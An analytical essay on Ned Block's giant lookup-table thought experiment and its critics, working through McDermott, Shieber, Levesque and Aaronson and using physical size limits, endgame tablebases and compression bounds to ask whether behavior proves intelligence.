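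McDermott also disputes the usual reasons for dismissing the machine. In a textbook on the philosophy of mind, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare it to a person who can find square roots only by looking them up in a table, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott calls this misplaced anthropomorphism, because it imagines a person doing the job of one part of a computer and then attributes that person's ignorance to the whole. Java programs run on software that looks up each next step in a table of codes, and nobody concludes from this that every Java program is stupid.

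Another complaint is that the tree-searcher never returns to an earlier state. McDermott replies that hardly any complex computation does. A computer running the full model of Bertha for an hour would also trace out a tree of states. A few kilobytes could number every position in that tree, and a diagram of the tree doesn't rule out that those bits encode her beliefs or the weights of a neural network. He is right that the tree shape alone proves nothing, because what matters is how the machine gets from one position to the next. But Block specified that his machine does this by finding a matching string.

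### What happens in step 4

The best answer on Block's behalf is in the fourth step, where the rewriting procedure works out Bertha's reaction in advance. The only way to find out what she would type about the rain is to run her program, or something equivalent, on a remark about the rain. If running that program amounts to thinking, as the third ground rule allows, then the thinking takes place during the rewriting, once for each branch. When the judge arrives, the program has already been run for every possible conversation, and the table records the results.

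McDermott describes the transformations as "perfectly mindless". The rules for rewriting code certainly are, but so is a processor that executes Bertha's program one instruction at a time, and he doesn't infer from this that the program has no mind. Whatever reason he has for not drawing that inference applies to the rewriting procedure too. The finished table is then related to the model as the recordings are to the actors, and his second rule excluded the recordings. His wording limits the rule to sentient beings, so he could say that it doesn't cover a model without conscious experience. But he argued for the rule on the grounds that the actors' mental states would be responsible for the behavior, and by assumption the model has mental states.

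This also explains where the mind goes. Each round of step 4 moves the reasoning behind one more reply from the conversation to the preparation. After the first round, Bertha's opening reply comes from storage and the program still reasons its way to the other forty-nine. After the last round, all fifty come from storage. The intelligence disappears from the conversation without any single step removing it, just as a theater that replaces a live play with film, one minute at a time, ends up with no live actors even if the audience never notices a change.

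McDermott anticipates a related objection, that by the end only dispositions to type things are left. He replies that Chisholm and Geach's objection to behaviorism fails here, because with a finite number of conversations one can finish translating a belief into behavior. He may be right, but Block's argument never relied on their objection. An accurate imitation has to match the complete list of what Bertha would type in every situation, but the dispute is over whether matching it is enough for belief.

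McDermott's argument does limit what Block can claim. Working programs are full of precomputed answers, and a mind with one stored reply would still be a mind, so the presence of a table proves little about whether a system is mindless. The argument also complicates Block's suggestion that the programmers could work out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological theory of her. If they do that on a computer, they are doing almost exactly what McDermott describes, and some of the intelligence Block credits to the programmers may belong to the computer model of her.

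### Tracing the table to its source

Five years before McDermott's preprint, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the same way of making the table but drew a different conclusion. His *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) is about consciousness, which McDermott sets aside. GLUT stands for "giant lookup table", and GAZP for "generalized anti-zombie principle". In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no conscious experience. The classic zombie is also a physical duplicate of a person, which a table isn't, but a body controlled by a table would still write papers about its inner life while apparently having no conscious experience.

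Yudkowsky asks where such a table could have come from. Philosophers don't normally have to explain the origin of the objects in their thought experiments, but he insists on an explanation here because a table that matches a human brain is so improbable. The obvious way to make one is to run a description of a brain on every possible input. This would create unimaginable numbers of people, most of them driven mad by nonsensical inputs. The table would then relay what conscious beings had worked out, much as a cellphone relays a caller's voice. He also considers someone who makes all possible tables and picks out the right one. In that case, whatever did the picking is probably conscious, and the table would again be relaying a conscious being's work.

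Yudkowsky gives two replies to a philosopher who stipulates that pure chance supplied the right table. He first says that the choice has moved to the philosopher, who is conscious and has to imagine what the table would say. This is clever but evasive, because a story can have an author and still describe something possible. His second reply is direct. If the table really were drawn by chance, he thinks it would not be conscious, since there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

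That puts him much closer to Block than to McDermott. He doesn't locate consciousness in the table in any of these cases, even when a conscious process made it. The table's origin explains why the conversation is so good, but it makes no difference to the table itself.

Yudkowsky also has an imaginary functionalist complain that the table has no way to form beliefs about beliefs or write anything to memory. A comment on *I just realised that infinite processing power creates a weird moral dilema*, a forum post, objects that a table could not imitate a human unless earlier inputs restricted which entries it could look up later, which is a kind of memory. The comment is right about memory, because the position in Block's tree records everything the judge has typed. But the tree-searcher never combines two remembered facts to get a third, because somebody or something took all such steps before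 the conversation started.

The parity table shows how strong the inference to a source can be. If someone filled its 1,048,576 rows by tossing coins, the chance of getting every row right would be 1 in 2^1,048,576. Anyone who finds a correct table can therefore be sure that some process computed parity or checked for it. But the bit-flipper and the program that counts the ones would have filled in the same rows, so no one can tell from the table which of them produced it.

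In agent foundations, the same idea can be used to defend the conjecture that systems that behave like agents have agent structure. A table that behaves like an agent is not a direct counterexample if the only way to produce it is an agent-like search. A program that prints every possible table is not one either, because something still has to pick out the right table. The longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent structure to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to the observer's attention.

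Block's accidental table meets none of these conditions, which is enough to refute any claim that the right behavior must have a mind somewhere behind it. It doesn't refute a claim about what observers should expect to find, because an event as unlikely as the coin-tossed parity table can safely be ignored. But protecting the conjecture this way makes it less informative. Sphex wasps, for example, respond to the same stimulus with the same routine each time. The conjecture survives if one says that evolution did the searching and the wasp's ancestors supplied the model of the world. Yet this explanation is almost no help in predicting how a wasp will cope with a new situation, because natural selection doesn't revise the routine during the wasp's life.

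A table produced by accident is a harder case for McDermott. He accepts that chance could in principle produce the table, along with one that settles any mathematical conjecture short enough to type, and continues a long proof whenever the judge adds "Hour 2", and another that composes symphonies in the style of Mozart. Nearly all the other tables chance could produce would type gibberish. He doubts that most of these tables have mental states, but asks how anyone could rule out that a table which passes for a person is a "hyperoptimized" version of a mind. The accidental table can be ruled out because nothing optimized it. If it still qualifies because its rows match those a mind would have produced, the argument no longer depends on the transformations. It then assumes that matching inputs and outputs is enough, which Block's opponent was supposed to show.

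### Substitution arguments about consciousness

Neuroscientists have faced a milder form of the same problem. In a recurrent network, units feed their activity back into the network, so its current activity depends partly on its earlier activity. In a feedforward network, signals pass through once, from input to output. A feedforward network can produce the same outputs as a recurrent network run for ten steps if it contains ten copies of the recurrent network's units, with each copy feeding the next. This is McDermott's loop unrolling without his step 4, in which the answers are worked out in advance.

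In 2019 Adrien Doerig and three co-authors based their "unfolding argument" on this fact. They aimed it mainly at integrated information theory, whose supporters hold that consciousness depends on how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and that a purely feedforward network has none. Experimenters usually rely on people's reports to learn what they are conscious of. An unfolded network would give the same reports as the original, so experiments that rely on reports could not show that only one of them was conscious. Doerig and his co-authors concluded that theories which tie consciousness to causal structure are either false or untestable.

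Marius Usher replied in 2021 that the equivalence covers only the static relation between inputs and outputs. The two networks can still differ in the timing of their activity and in how they react when something disturbs their structure. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the networks are indistinguishable, but it is less effective against the argument itself, because an experimenter who can tell them apart still has to find out which, if either, is conscious.

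In December 2025 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel applied this kind of reasoning to language models. A typical language model produces each piece of text by a feedforward pass through weights that stay fixed while people use it. A much simpler feedforward network, or a lookup table, could in principle produce the same outputs. Hoel argues that no testable, non-trivial theory of consciousness could count those substitutes as conscious, and that the same is true of language models because they are so similar to the substitutes. He thinks the argument doesn't apply to human brains because they never stop learning. Each experience changes the brain, so a fixed substitute would soon stop matching its behavior.

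The exemption for brains looks like the weakest part. Aunt Bertha learns the judge's name during the test, and Block's tree matches her responses without any change to its entries, because every possible history has its own branch. Over any fixed period, a table with room for all the branches can match a system whether or not that system learns.

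## How large a table would have to be

Complete lookup tables already exist for some tasks. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions that can come up in play, so a list of the best move in each takes a few kilobytes, and a program that follows the list never loses. Nobody can build such a table for all of chess, but programmers have built them for endings with only a few pieces left on the board.

A chess endgame table records whether the player to move wins, draws or loses in each position if both sides play perfectly. Programs build the table backwards from the checkmates. They mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. They repeat this until no more positions can be marked, and the remaining positions are draws. To choose a move, a program looks up the position that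 each legal move leads to.

By 2005, programmers had finished the chess endgame tables for six pieces, counting the two kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man later completed the first free set for seven, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. It stores about 424 trillion positions in roughly 18 terabytes, only a third of a bit per position, because long runs of similar entries compress well.

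Nobody has finished the tables for eight pieces. In February 2026 the free chess site Lichess put online a large subset made by Marc Bourzutschky. Lichess' *Op1* gives its size as 63 tebibytes, or about 69 terabytes. According to a post that Ajedrecista (2026) quotes in *Tablebase suggestion*, a thread on a chess programming forum, the subset covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. In the same thread, Kryukov (2026) counts 87,076,702,767,652 positions in the largest eight-piece ending (king, rook, bishop, knight and pawn against king, bishop and knight). That is about a fifth as many as in the entire seven-piece set.

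In a test posted in the same 2026 thread, the chess program Stockfish played 50,000 fast games against a copy of itself that could consult the six-piece tables. The version without tables scored 49.8%, within the margin of error of an even match, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told which version was using the tables.

Endgame tables stay this small because programmers index them by position, so every sequence of moves that leads to the same position shares one entry. Tic-tac-toe, for example, has 255,168 complete games but only 5,478 positions. A conversation has no equivalent of a board position that sums up what has happened so far, and a remark from forty minutes ago may matter to the next reply, so Block's tree has a separate branch for every history.

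### Counting conversations

Block bases his figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour-long test contains a hundred sentences. A hundred free choices among 10¹⁵ sentences give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

Block's total of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ is about right for the tree version of the machine, but only because two errors cancel. The first is counting branches for the machine's remarks as well as the judge's. The tree stores only one reply to each remark, so it branches only when the judge speaks, and fifty remarks from the judge would give 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The second is limiting the judge to the 10¹⁵ remarks that make sense, when the judge is free to type nonsense. Using Miller's 10³⁰ for each of the fifty remarks brings the total back to 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

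McDermott counts what a judge could actually type. He allows up to 500 characters at a time, and with 95 possible characters that makes 7.3 × 10⁹⁸⁸ inputs, nearly all of them gibberish. He therefore restricts the judge to at most 85 words, mostly from the 10,000 most common, with up to 40 characters for names and other new words and up to ten punctuation marks. By his "extremely crude" estimate, this leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ inputs at a single point in the tree. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths. (The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters, is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down.)

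With 10^367 possible inputs at each point, fifty exchanges give about 10^18,350 possible input sequences. The 2013 draft gives 10^17,500, which looks like a multiplication error. The version published in 2014 allows 10^445 inputs at each point, which would come to 10^22,250. All three totals are somewhat too high for an hour-long test. To enter fifty inputs of 500 characters, the judge would have to type about seven characters a second without pausing, which would leave no time for replies.

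None of these corrections makes the table more practical. If the judge could choose from only ten remarks at each turn, a tree for fifty exchanges would still have 10⁵⁰ branches, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

### The longest test a table could pass

Shieber approached the problem from the other end in 2007. He asked how long a test a table could cover if it were as large as physics allows. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked the answer out in more detail. The calculation has four steps:

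1. Estimate how many bits the machine could store.
2. Allow the table at least one bit for each different thing the judge might say, so it cannot cover more possibilities than it has bits.
3. Estimate how fast the possibilities multiply. English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, or five per word. At 200 spoken words a minute, that comes to 16.7 bits a second, so in *t* seconds the judge could have said any of about 2^(16.7*t*) things.
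4. Find the *t* at which the possibilities use up the bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of bits, divided by 16.7.

The most generous version puts one bit in every cubic Planck length of a sphere 13.8 billion light-years across. Light has been traveling for about 13.8 billion years, and Shieber takes that as the limit on what could affect the machine. The sphere would hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, and dividing by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds.

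Most of this store would be useless, because its contents could not reach the judge in time. In a test of 36.6 seconds, a signal can come from at most 36.6 light-seconds away. A store of that radius could hold a table for a test of only 27.2 seconds, and a shorter test reduces the usable radius again. Repeating the calculation until the figure stops changing gives 27.1 seconds. This limit does not depend on the age of the universe, so Shieber can drop the one assumption that depended on when somebody runs the test. Requiring the signal to travel out and back lowers the limit only slightly, to 26.9 seconds.

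One bit per cubic Planck length overestimates how much information a region can hold. Work on quantum gravity indicates that the maximum depends on the region's surface area, not its volume, which is known as the holographic principle. This reduces the limit to 24.5 seconds for the whole sphere and 18.1 seconds with signal delay. The earlier paper had already used the principle against Block's suggestion that infinitely divisible matter might let the tapes fit inside a head, because the principle limits information however finely matter divides.

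| Store | Bits | Judge's words | Seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere 13.8 billion light-years across, one bit per cubic Planck length | 5 × 10¹⁸³ | 122 | 36.6 |
| Same density, with signal delay | 10¹³⁶ | 90 | 27.1 |
| Surface-area limit, with signal delay | 10⁹¹ | 60 | 18.1 |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimeter | 2 × 10²⁸ | 19 | 5.6 |

The calculation mistakenly uses 1.616 × 10³⁵ Planck lengths to the meter instead of 6.19 × 10³⁴. Correcting this shortens the times by a quarter of a second at most. Much bigger errors would also have little effect, because each extra second of speech multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A universe ten times as old would add 0.6 seconds. In the 2007 paper, Shieber supposes that his estimate of the universe's capacity is too low by a thousand orders of magnitude. The judge would then need about 800 words, or four minutes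 of speech.

Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) describes the limit as "no more than a few seconds" and says the argument assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics. These statements aren't quite consistent, because the laws of physics alone give a limit of 18 to 27 seconds, while the 5.6-second figure also assumes a machine of a certain size with a storage density that engineers might plausibly reach.

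The number of words is a better guide than the number of seconds, because only the judge's words make the tree branch and the time the machine spends talking shouldn't count. Typing is also slower than speech. At 40 words a minute, the 122 words of the most generous case take three minutes to type. A judge who types for half of a five-minute interview produces about 100 words, which exceeds the limits that allow for signal delay but not the most generous limit. In Block's hour, the same judge would type about 1,200 words, ten times the most generous limit.

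A table that could pass Block's test therefore could not actually exist. His argument against defining intelligence by behavior still holds, since it requires only that such a machine be logically possible. But if a real machine converses well for long enough, and the conversation is good evidence of how it would have replied to other remarks, we can rule out that it uses a complete table.

### From a sample of conversations to a capacity

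That second condition needs its own argument, because a judge observes only the conversation that takes place. A machine that stored only that conversation in advance would need a few thousand characters. A table becomes impossibly large only if it must also cover the conversations that never take place.

Shieber fills this gap with the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a verifier tests someone's claim with random challenges and accepts it with a small, known chance of error. In his example, someone claims that two large diagrams of dots and lines have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks which one it was. If the structures differ, someone who can tell them apart will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the redrawn diagram gives no clue, and the chance of guessing right *k* times in a row is 1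 in 2^*k*.

For conversation, he treats a machine as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The judge picks *k* of them at random, and the machine passes if it responds sensibly in at least three quarters. A machine without the capacity fails in at least half of all possible conversations, so its expected number of failures in the test is at least *k*/2. It passes only if it fails in *k*/4 or fewer. By the Chernoff bound, a standard result, if the expected number of failures is μ, the chance of falling short of it by a fraction δ or more is at most e^(−μδ²/2). With μ = *k*/2 and δ = 1/2, the machine's chance of passing is at most e^(−*k*/16).

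After 100 tests, the chance of wrongly passing a machine is therefore at most about 1 in 520, and after 300 it is at most 1 in 1.4 × 10⁸. The paper gives 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 tests and concludes that testing a population the size of humanity should produce no false passes, but the formula would allow nearly sixty among eight billion. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because a sharper form of the same bound puts the chance below 1 in 10¹⁷.

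This result means that storing only some of the conversations does little to solve the space problem. A table that covers half of them needs half as many rows, but the space saved lengthens the test it can handle by only 0.06 seconds. Covering only one conversation in a million adds about 1.2 seconds, and such a table would almost certainly fail.

The bound depends on the judge drawing conversations uniformly and independently from all the possible ones. Real judges instead say hello, ask where the other party comes from and mention the weather. If programmers stored the thousand most likely remarks at each of three turns, the table would have a billion entries and fit on an ordinary disk. If each of the judge's remarks had a 91% chance of being among those stored, the machine could answer all three remarks in about three quarters of its interviews. So a real table could pass a short test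 with a conventional judge, even though a table covering a minute of unrestricted questions would exceed the physical limits.

The same method fails for an hour-long interview. Fifty turns with a thousand stored remarks at each would need 10¹⁵⁰ entries. With a 91% chance of getting through each turn, the machine would finish fewer than one interview in a hundred. Shieber points out in a footnote that a suspicious judge can also do better than random sampling by choosing each question based on earlier answers.

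Someone who reads the transcript has weaker evidence than the judge. The judge may have kept to topics the programmers had prepared, and the transcript would look just as good. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo", which convinces an audience but not the people who arranged it. Interactive proofs have the same limitation, since only the verifier knows that the challenges were random.

Shieber says only that Block's argument that passing the test isn't enough for intelligence fails, and that another argument for the same conclusion might succeed. His paper contains a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's remarks to the other. The program needs almost no storage and has no intelligence, so showing that a machine is too small to be a lookup table does not show that it thinks.

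### A small table with added tricks

The complete table is too big to build, but Block's smaller hybrid, which borrows some of ELIZA's tricks, only has to do as well as most people. Block thought many people in a long test would ramble from the start, and some would use nearly every remark to complain about how long Turing tests are. He accepted that a long enough test would require a machine so large that it collapsed into a black hole. But he thought that with enough ingenuity, programmers might build a machine that could handle an ordinary human conversation without reaching that size.

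To remember the judge's name, a complete tree needs a separate subtree for each possible name, such as Pradeep, Fred or Michio, although the subtrees differ only in the name. A programmer could replace them all with a single subtree and a storage location, which McDermott calls a register, for whatever name the judge gives. When the judge asks for the name, the program copies it from the register into its reply. McDermott's first ground rule excludes this machine because the rule requires the table to be exhaustive.

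McDermott objects that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If any programming technique counts as a trick, then any program that could pass the test would count as a table with tricks added, however it worked. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have an almost exhaustive program that avoids the hard problems of AI. He also says that registers and similar devices would not significantly reduce a number like 10^17,500.

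He is right that a few registers would not be enough. But his rule only determines which machine the argument is about, and gives no reason to think that every program small enough to build would have to be intelligent. His evidence for that claim is the poor record of chatbots up to 2013. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modeled on Turing's test, interviews usually lasted five minutes and the organizers asked judges not to probe too sharply. Even so, the programs were "ridiculously easy to expose". Some contestants recommended printing long prepared speeches to use up the time. This makes sense on Shieber's figures, because it reduces how many words the judge can type, but it is little evidence about programs built in other ways.

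The disagreement is easier to judge by looking at how each trick saves space. To shrink the tree by hundreds of orders of magnitude, a program has to treat many different histories alike, as an endgame table does when different games reach the same position. When Block's rambling aunt ignores what the judge has just typed, every possible remark can lead to the same subtree. The register also merges subtrees, but it stores the one fact that distinguishes them, which the program can use wherever it becomes relevant.

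A hybrid that relies on forgetting is still as simple as Block wanted, and it might do well against a judge who expects a bored or talkative person. But a judge who asks about something said ten minutes earlier has a good chance of exposing it. Registers would help the hybrid with such questions, but a stored name is only useful when the judge asks for it. If the judge mentions that Pradeep is older than Fred and that Fred is older than Michio, and later asks who is the youngest, the program has to combine two stored facts or have an answer ready for every set of names and ages. Combining facts goes beyond the simple lookup on which Block based his case against the machine, and storing every answer makes the table enormous again.

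## What limits on size and computation prove

It is hard to say what a small program would have to contain to converse well, but much easier to say what it would have to contain to do addition. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Levesque imagined a Summation Room, where someone who doesn't know how to add receives a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum using only a book of instructions.

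Levesque was answering Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a room and following a book of instructions for which Chinese characters to write in reply to messages in Chinese. People outside would take him for a fluent speaker, although he understood no Chinese. Critics replied that the whole system, Searle plus the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the book, throw it away and still not understand. Levesque objects that this depends on the book. If it were a huge English-Chinese manual, anyone who memorized it would have learned Chinese as a second language. He argues that Searle needs a book that would produce the behavior without teaching the ability, and that no such book can exist.

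The Summation Room's first book is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, then the section for the second, and eventually reaches a page with the sum. Levesque agrees with Searle that someone who uses this book isn't adding. But the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, more than the largest store Shieber allows for could hold. A partial table wouldn't help, because if it held 10²⁰ sums, the chance of finding a random list of numbers in it would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

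The second book is about as long as a pamphlet. It contains four procedures:

1. Find the sum of two digits in a 10 × 10 grid. For 7 and 8, the grid gives 15.
2. Add one digit to a three-digit number by using the grid three times. To add 7 to 158, look up 7 and 8 to get 15, so the last digit is 5. Then look up 1 and 5 to get 06, so the middle digit is 6, and finally 0 and 1 to get 01. The answer is 165.
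3. Use the second procedure to add up a column of twenty digits.
4. Work through the columns from right to left. Write down the last digit of each column's total and carry the rest into the next column.

Levesque says that a person who memorizes this book has learned to add, even if the book uses unfamiliar symbols for the digits, so the person never realizes the procedures have anything to do with numbers.

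The grid is still a lookup table, and Levesque considers books with bigger ones. A 100 × 100 grid lets the person take the digits two at a time, and a device with all 10²⁰ sums of two ten-digit numbers lets them take ten at a time. He counts both as ways of adding. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and he would no longer say the person could add. The procedures for twenty numbers, by contrast, would work for a list of any length with perhaps one more page of instructions. Strictly, someone with the pamphlet can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and Levesque says we credit them with addition in general as a "courtesy".

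### From sums to conversation

Levesque thinks that once the table is too large, the only way to get the sums right is to split the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results. He would call any such procedure addition, however odd it was. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a way of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers that takes roughly *n*^1.58 steps, where the school method takes *n*². The two methods look very different, but nobody denies that both are multiplication.

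Physical limits rule out the table, and Levesque then counts every remaining general method as addition. That second step is partly a decision about words. It seems harmless for arithmetic, because being able to add means little more than having a reliable general method for finding sums.

It is less clear that the same reasoning works for Chinese. Levesque asks why anyone should expect a long conversation to be easier to fake than a 12-digit answer to a single 200-digit message. This is a good challenge to Searle, who says very little about the book in his thought experiment. But a program can give many vague replies and still hold a good conversation, while its answer to a sum has to be exactly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that even if the table is too big for anyone to build, there might be other ways to simulate intelligence without having any.

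### What Aaronson leaves unproved

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) uses the lookup table against the claim that no computer could ever pass the Turing test. He supposes that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table like Block's could cover every conversation up to that length. The table would be far too big to exist, but finite, and a computer can in principle look things up in any finite table. So no theorem about what computers cannot compute at all could show that they must fail the test.

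Aaronson mainly argues against the physicist Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Penrose responded to the lookup table by saying that a computer might contain the right answers by chance, without any understanding. Aaronson thinks this abandons the original goal of finding a task that people can do and computers can't, and that if we have to look inside the computer anyway, it is unclear why the argument needs Gödel's theorem.

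Anyone who wants to show that computers will fail the test therefore has to argue about resources. Complexity theorists distinguish exponential growth, like that of Block's table, from polynomial growth, which stays below some fixed power of the problem's size. Aaronson states the strongest claim an opponent of AI could make: any program that passes the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so no program does much better than the table. If this were true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a human brain.

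Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for the claim and saw little hope of proving it, since complexity theorists hadn't even been able to prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. They still haven't. The claim looks much less plausible than in 2011, because language models on ordinary servers now hold conversations far longer than any table could cover.

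Many of Searle's critics granted that a giant table understands nothing, but argued more ambitiously that a compact, efficient program with the same behavior would need abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, because otherwise nobody could explain how it was so compact. Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" but doesn't endorse it. If the argument is right, a small program would have a mind because it is small, while an enormous program with exactly the same behavior would not have one.

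No known theorem proves that a small system must use concepts and reasoning. Four results establish weaker conclusions about how fast tables grow, how rare small programs are, how well short rules predict, and which histories a machine has to distinguish.

### Tables grow and programs don't

A tester who knows a program's length but can't read its code can still rule out a lookup table. A program that computes a function doesn't have to be longer to handle more inputs, but a table needs an entry for every input it gets right. After enough correct answers, the tester can conclude that the program is too short to be a table. In *ruling out lookup tables*, a 2025 post, Harwood works out how many answers are enough, even if the programmer compresses the table as well as possible.

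A table for *m* inputs has *N* = 2*m* cells, half for inputs and half for outputs. To compress it, the programmer replaces each string with a codeword and gives the shortest codewords to the strings that appear most often. But if a program must read the codewords one after another without separators, making some of them short forces others to be long, because the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords cannot exceed 1. The best code gives a string that appears *k* times a codeword of log₂(*N*/*k*) bits. If no string appears twice, the whole table takes at least 2*m* log₂(2*m*) bits.

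For example, suppose a black box has a program of 10,000 bits. A table of 501 answers would need at least 9,989 bits and might just fit, but a table of 502 would need at least 10,011. So after 502 correct answers, with all the inputs and outputs different, the tester can rule out a table. The post recommends choosing inputs with varied outputs, because repeated outputs compress well. According to the post, a table may be the shorter program if the box only has to handle a few inputs.

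The post calls its formula a hard bound, but the bound holds only for tables that store their inputs. For the table of 20-bit parities, the formula gives 23 bits a row, 21 for the input and 2 for the output. A programmer could instead list the answers in the numerical order of their inputs and leave out the inputs, which takes one bit a row. Chess endgame tables save space similarly. The argument still works, because a table with one bit per answer eventually outgrows any program of fixed length, but the tester needs many more correct answers. A 10,000-bit program could store nearly 10,000 one-bit answers.

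A commenter under the post raised a harder case, a program that uses a hash function to turn an input of any length into a short number, then uses that number to pick a row from a small table. This gives it an answer for every possible input. The commenter suggested counting the different outputs instead of the inputs, and the author agreed that this is the right limit for anyone who wants to exclude tables from every part of a program. The limit is weak, though, since parity has only two outputs. Another commenter described a program that can check an answer but can't work one out directly, so it tries every possible answer until one passes. This program is small and isn't a table, but it also doesn't work the way most people would expect.

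Even without such devices, a tester who rules out a table learns little about what the program does instead. The post acknowledges that the program might compute some other function that happens to give the same answers on the inputs tested.

### Small circuits are rare

A small system that gets many answers right must be doing something special, because most functions need very large circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most yes-or-no functions of *n* bits need a circuit with about 2^*n*/*n* gates. Lecture notes by Beame and Sabharwal (2004) present this alongside Lupanov's 1965 proof that about the same number of gates is enough for any such function.

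Shannon's proof only requires counting. A function of 20-bit inputs gives a one-bit answer for each of 1,048,576 inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 different functions. Describing a gate means choosing one of the 16 possible operations on two bits and a source for each of its two inputs. With 30,000 gates, there are fewer than 2^1,013,000 ways to make these choices, so fewer than one function in 2^35,000 has a circuit that small. This count includes the same circuit many times with its gates numbered differently. Correcting for that raises the size a typical function needs to about 2^20/20, or 52,429 gates.

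Parity needs a far smaller circuit than a typical Boolean function. For 20 bits, it takes 19 gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.

The same counting works for programs and for incomplete tests. There are at most 2^*b* programs of *b* bits, but *m* yes-or-no answers can form 2^*m* patterns. If 1,100 answers are chosen by coin toss, the chance that at least one 1,000-bit program reproduces them all is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A 1,000-bit program that gets 1,100 answers right is therefore almost certainly exploiting a regularity in them.

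A small program that passes a test may be exploiting a different regularity from the one the tester cares about. Aaronson gives the example of asking whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. The question belongs both to a family that people find hard, about large numbers in general, and to one they find trivial, about large numbers that end in 0. If all of a tester's numbers happened to end in 0, a tiny program that always answered "composite" would get a perfect score by exploiting a real regularity that came from the tester's choice of questions.

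The counting argument proves that nearly all functions need enormous circuits, but it doesn't identify any particular hard function, so it doesn't show whether "reply sensibly to this conversation" is one. It therefore doesn't settle Aaronson's question about the Turing test, although both concern the same kind of size.

### What a short rule's record predicts

Aaronson asks how often a short rule that has been right so far will be right in future, and he discusses this as a version of David Hume's problem of induction. Someone who has seen 500 black ravens expects the next one to be black, and Hume asked what justifies this expectation. A branch of learning theory that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984 gives a partial answer, often called the Occam bound after the principle that simpler explanations are better.

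Take a rule that someone can write down in *b* bits, and suppose that it fits all of *m* examples drawn at random from some source. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the proportion of new examples from that source that the rule gets wrong is at most

(*b* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

The proof is short:

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the source. Its chance of fitting one random example is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of fitting all *m* is less than (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
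2. There are at most 2^*b* rules of *b* bits. The chance that at least one bad rule fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^*b* × e^(−ε*m*).
3. Set this equal to δ and solve for ε.

If a rule of 1,000 bits fits 100,000 examples, then with δ = 0.01 its error rate on new ones is at most 0.7%. A table that stores one bit for each example has *b* = *m*, so the formula's upper limit on the error rate is at least 69%. This limit is useless for yes-or-no questions, since random guessing gets only half of them wrong. Large neural networks have the same problem. A network with a billion 16-bit weights would have to fit over a trillion examples before the formula guaranteed an error rate of at most 1%. The guarantee improves if someone can compress the network without changing its answers on the examples, because *b* can then be the compressed length.

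The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the word "grue", which in Aaronson's version means green before 2030 and blue afterwards. In a language that has "grue" but no word for green, "all emeralds are green" takes longer to say than "all emeralds are grue". Aaronson argues that such choices of vocabulary usually change lengths only by a constant factor or less, so they matter less as problems grow. For a bound like this one, it matters more that the language is fixed before anyone sees the examples. Otherwise, someone could design a language that gives the entire table a one-letter name, and the table would count as a very short rule.

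The tester needs to know the rule's size only if the same examples may have been used to choose the rule, as happens in training. With 100,000 fresh examples, drawn after the rule is final, the number of possible rules no longer matters and the limit becomes ln(1/δ)/*m*, or about 0.005%, even if the rule is a gigantic table. Fresh examples are therefore better evidence of accuracy than size is, but weaker evidence about mechanism, because a table that covers almost everything the source produces would also pass.

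Aaronson regards the restriction to a single source as the theory's most serious drawback. He compares it to preparing for an exam by solving last year's problems. Physicists want theories that also work in situations unlike any they have observed, and he knows of no comparable theorem for such situations.

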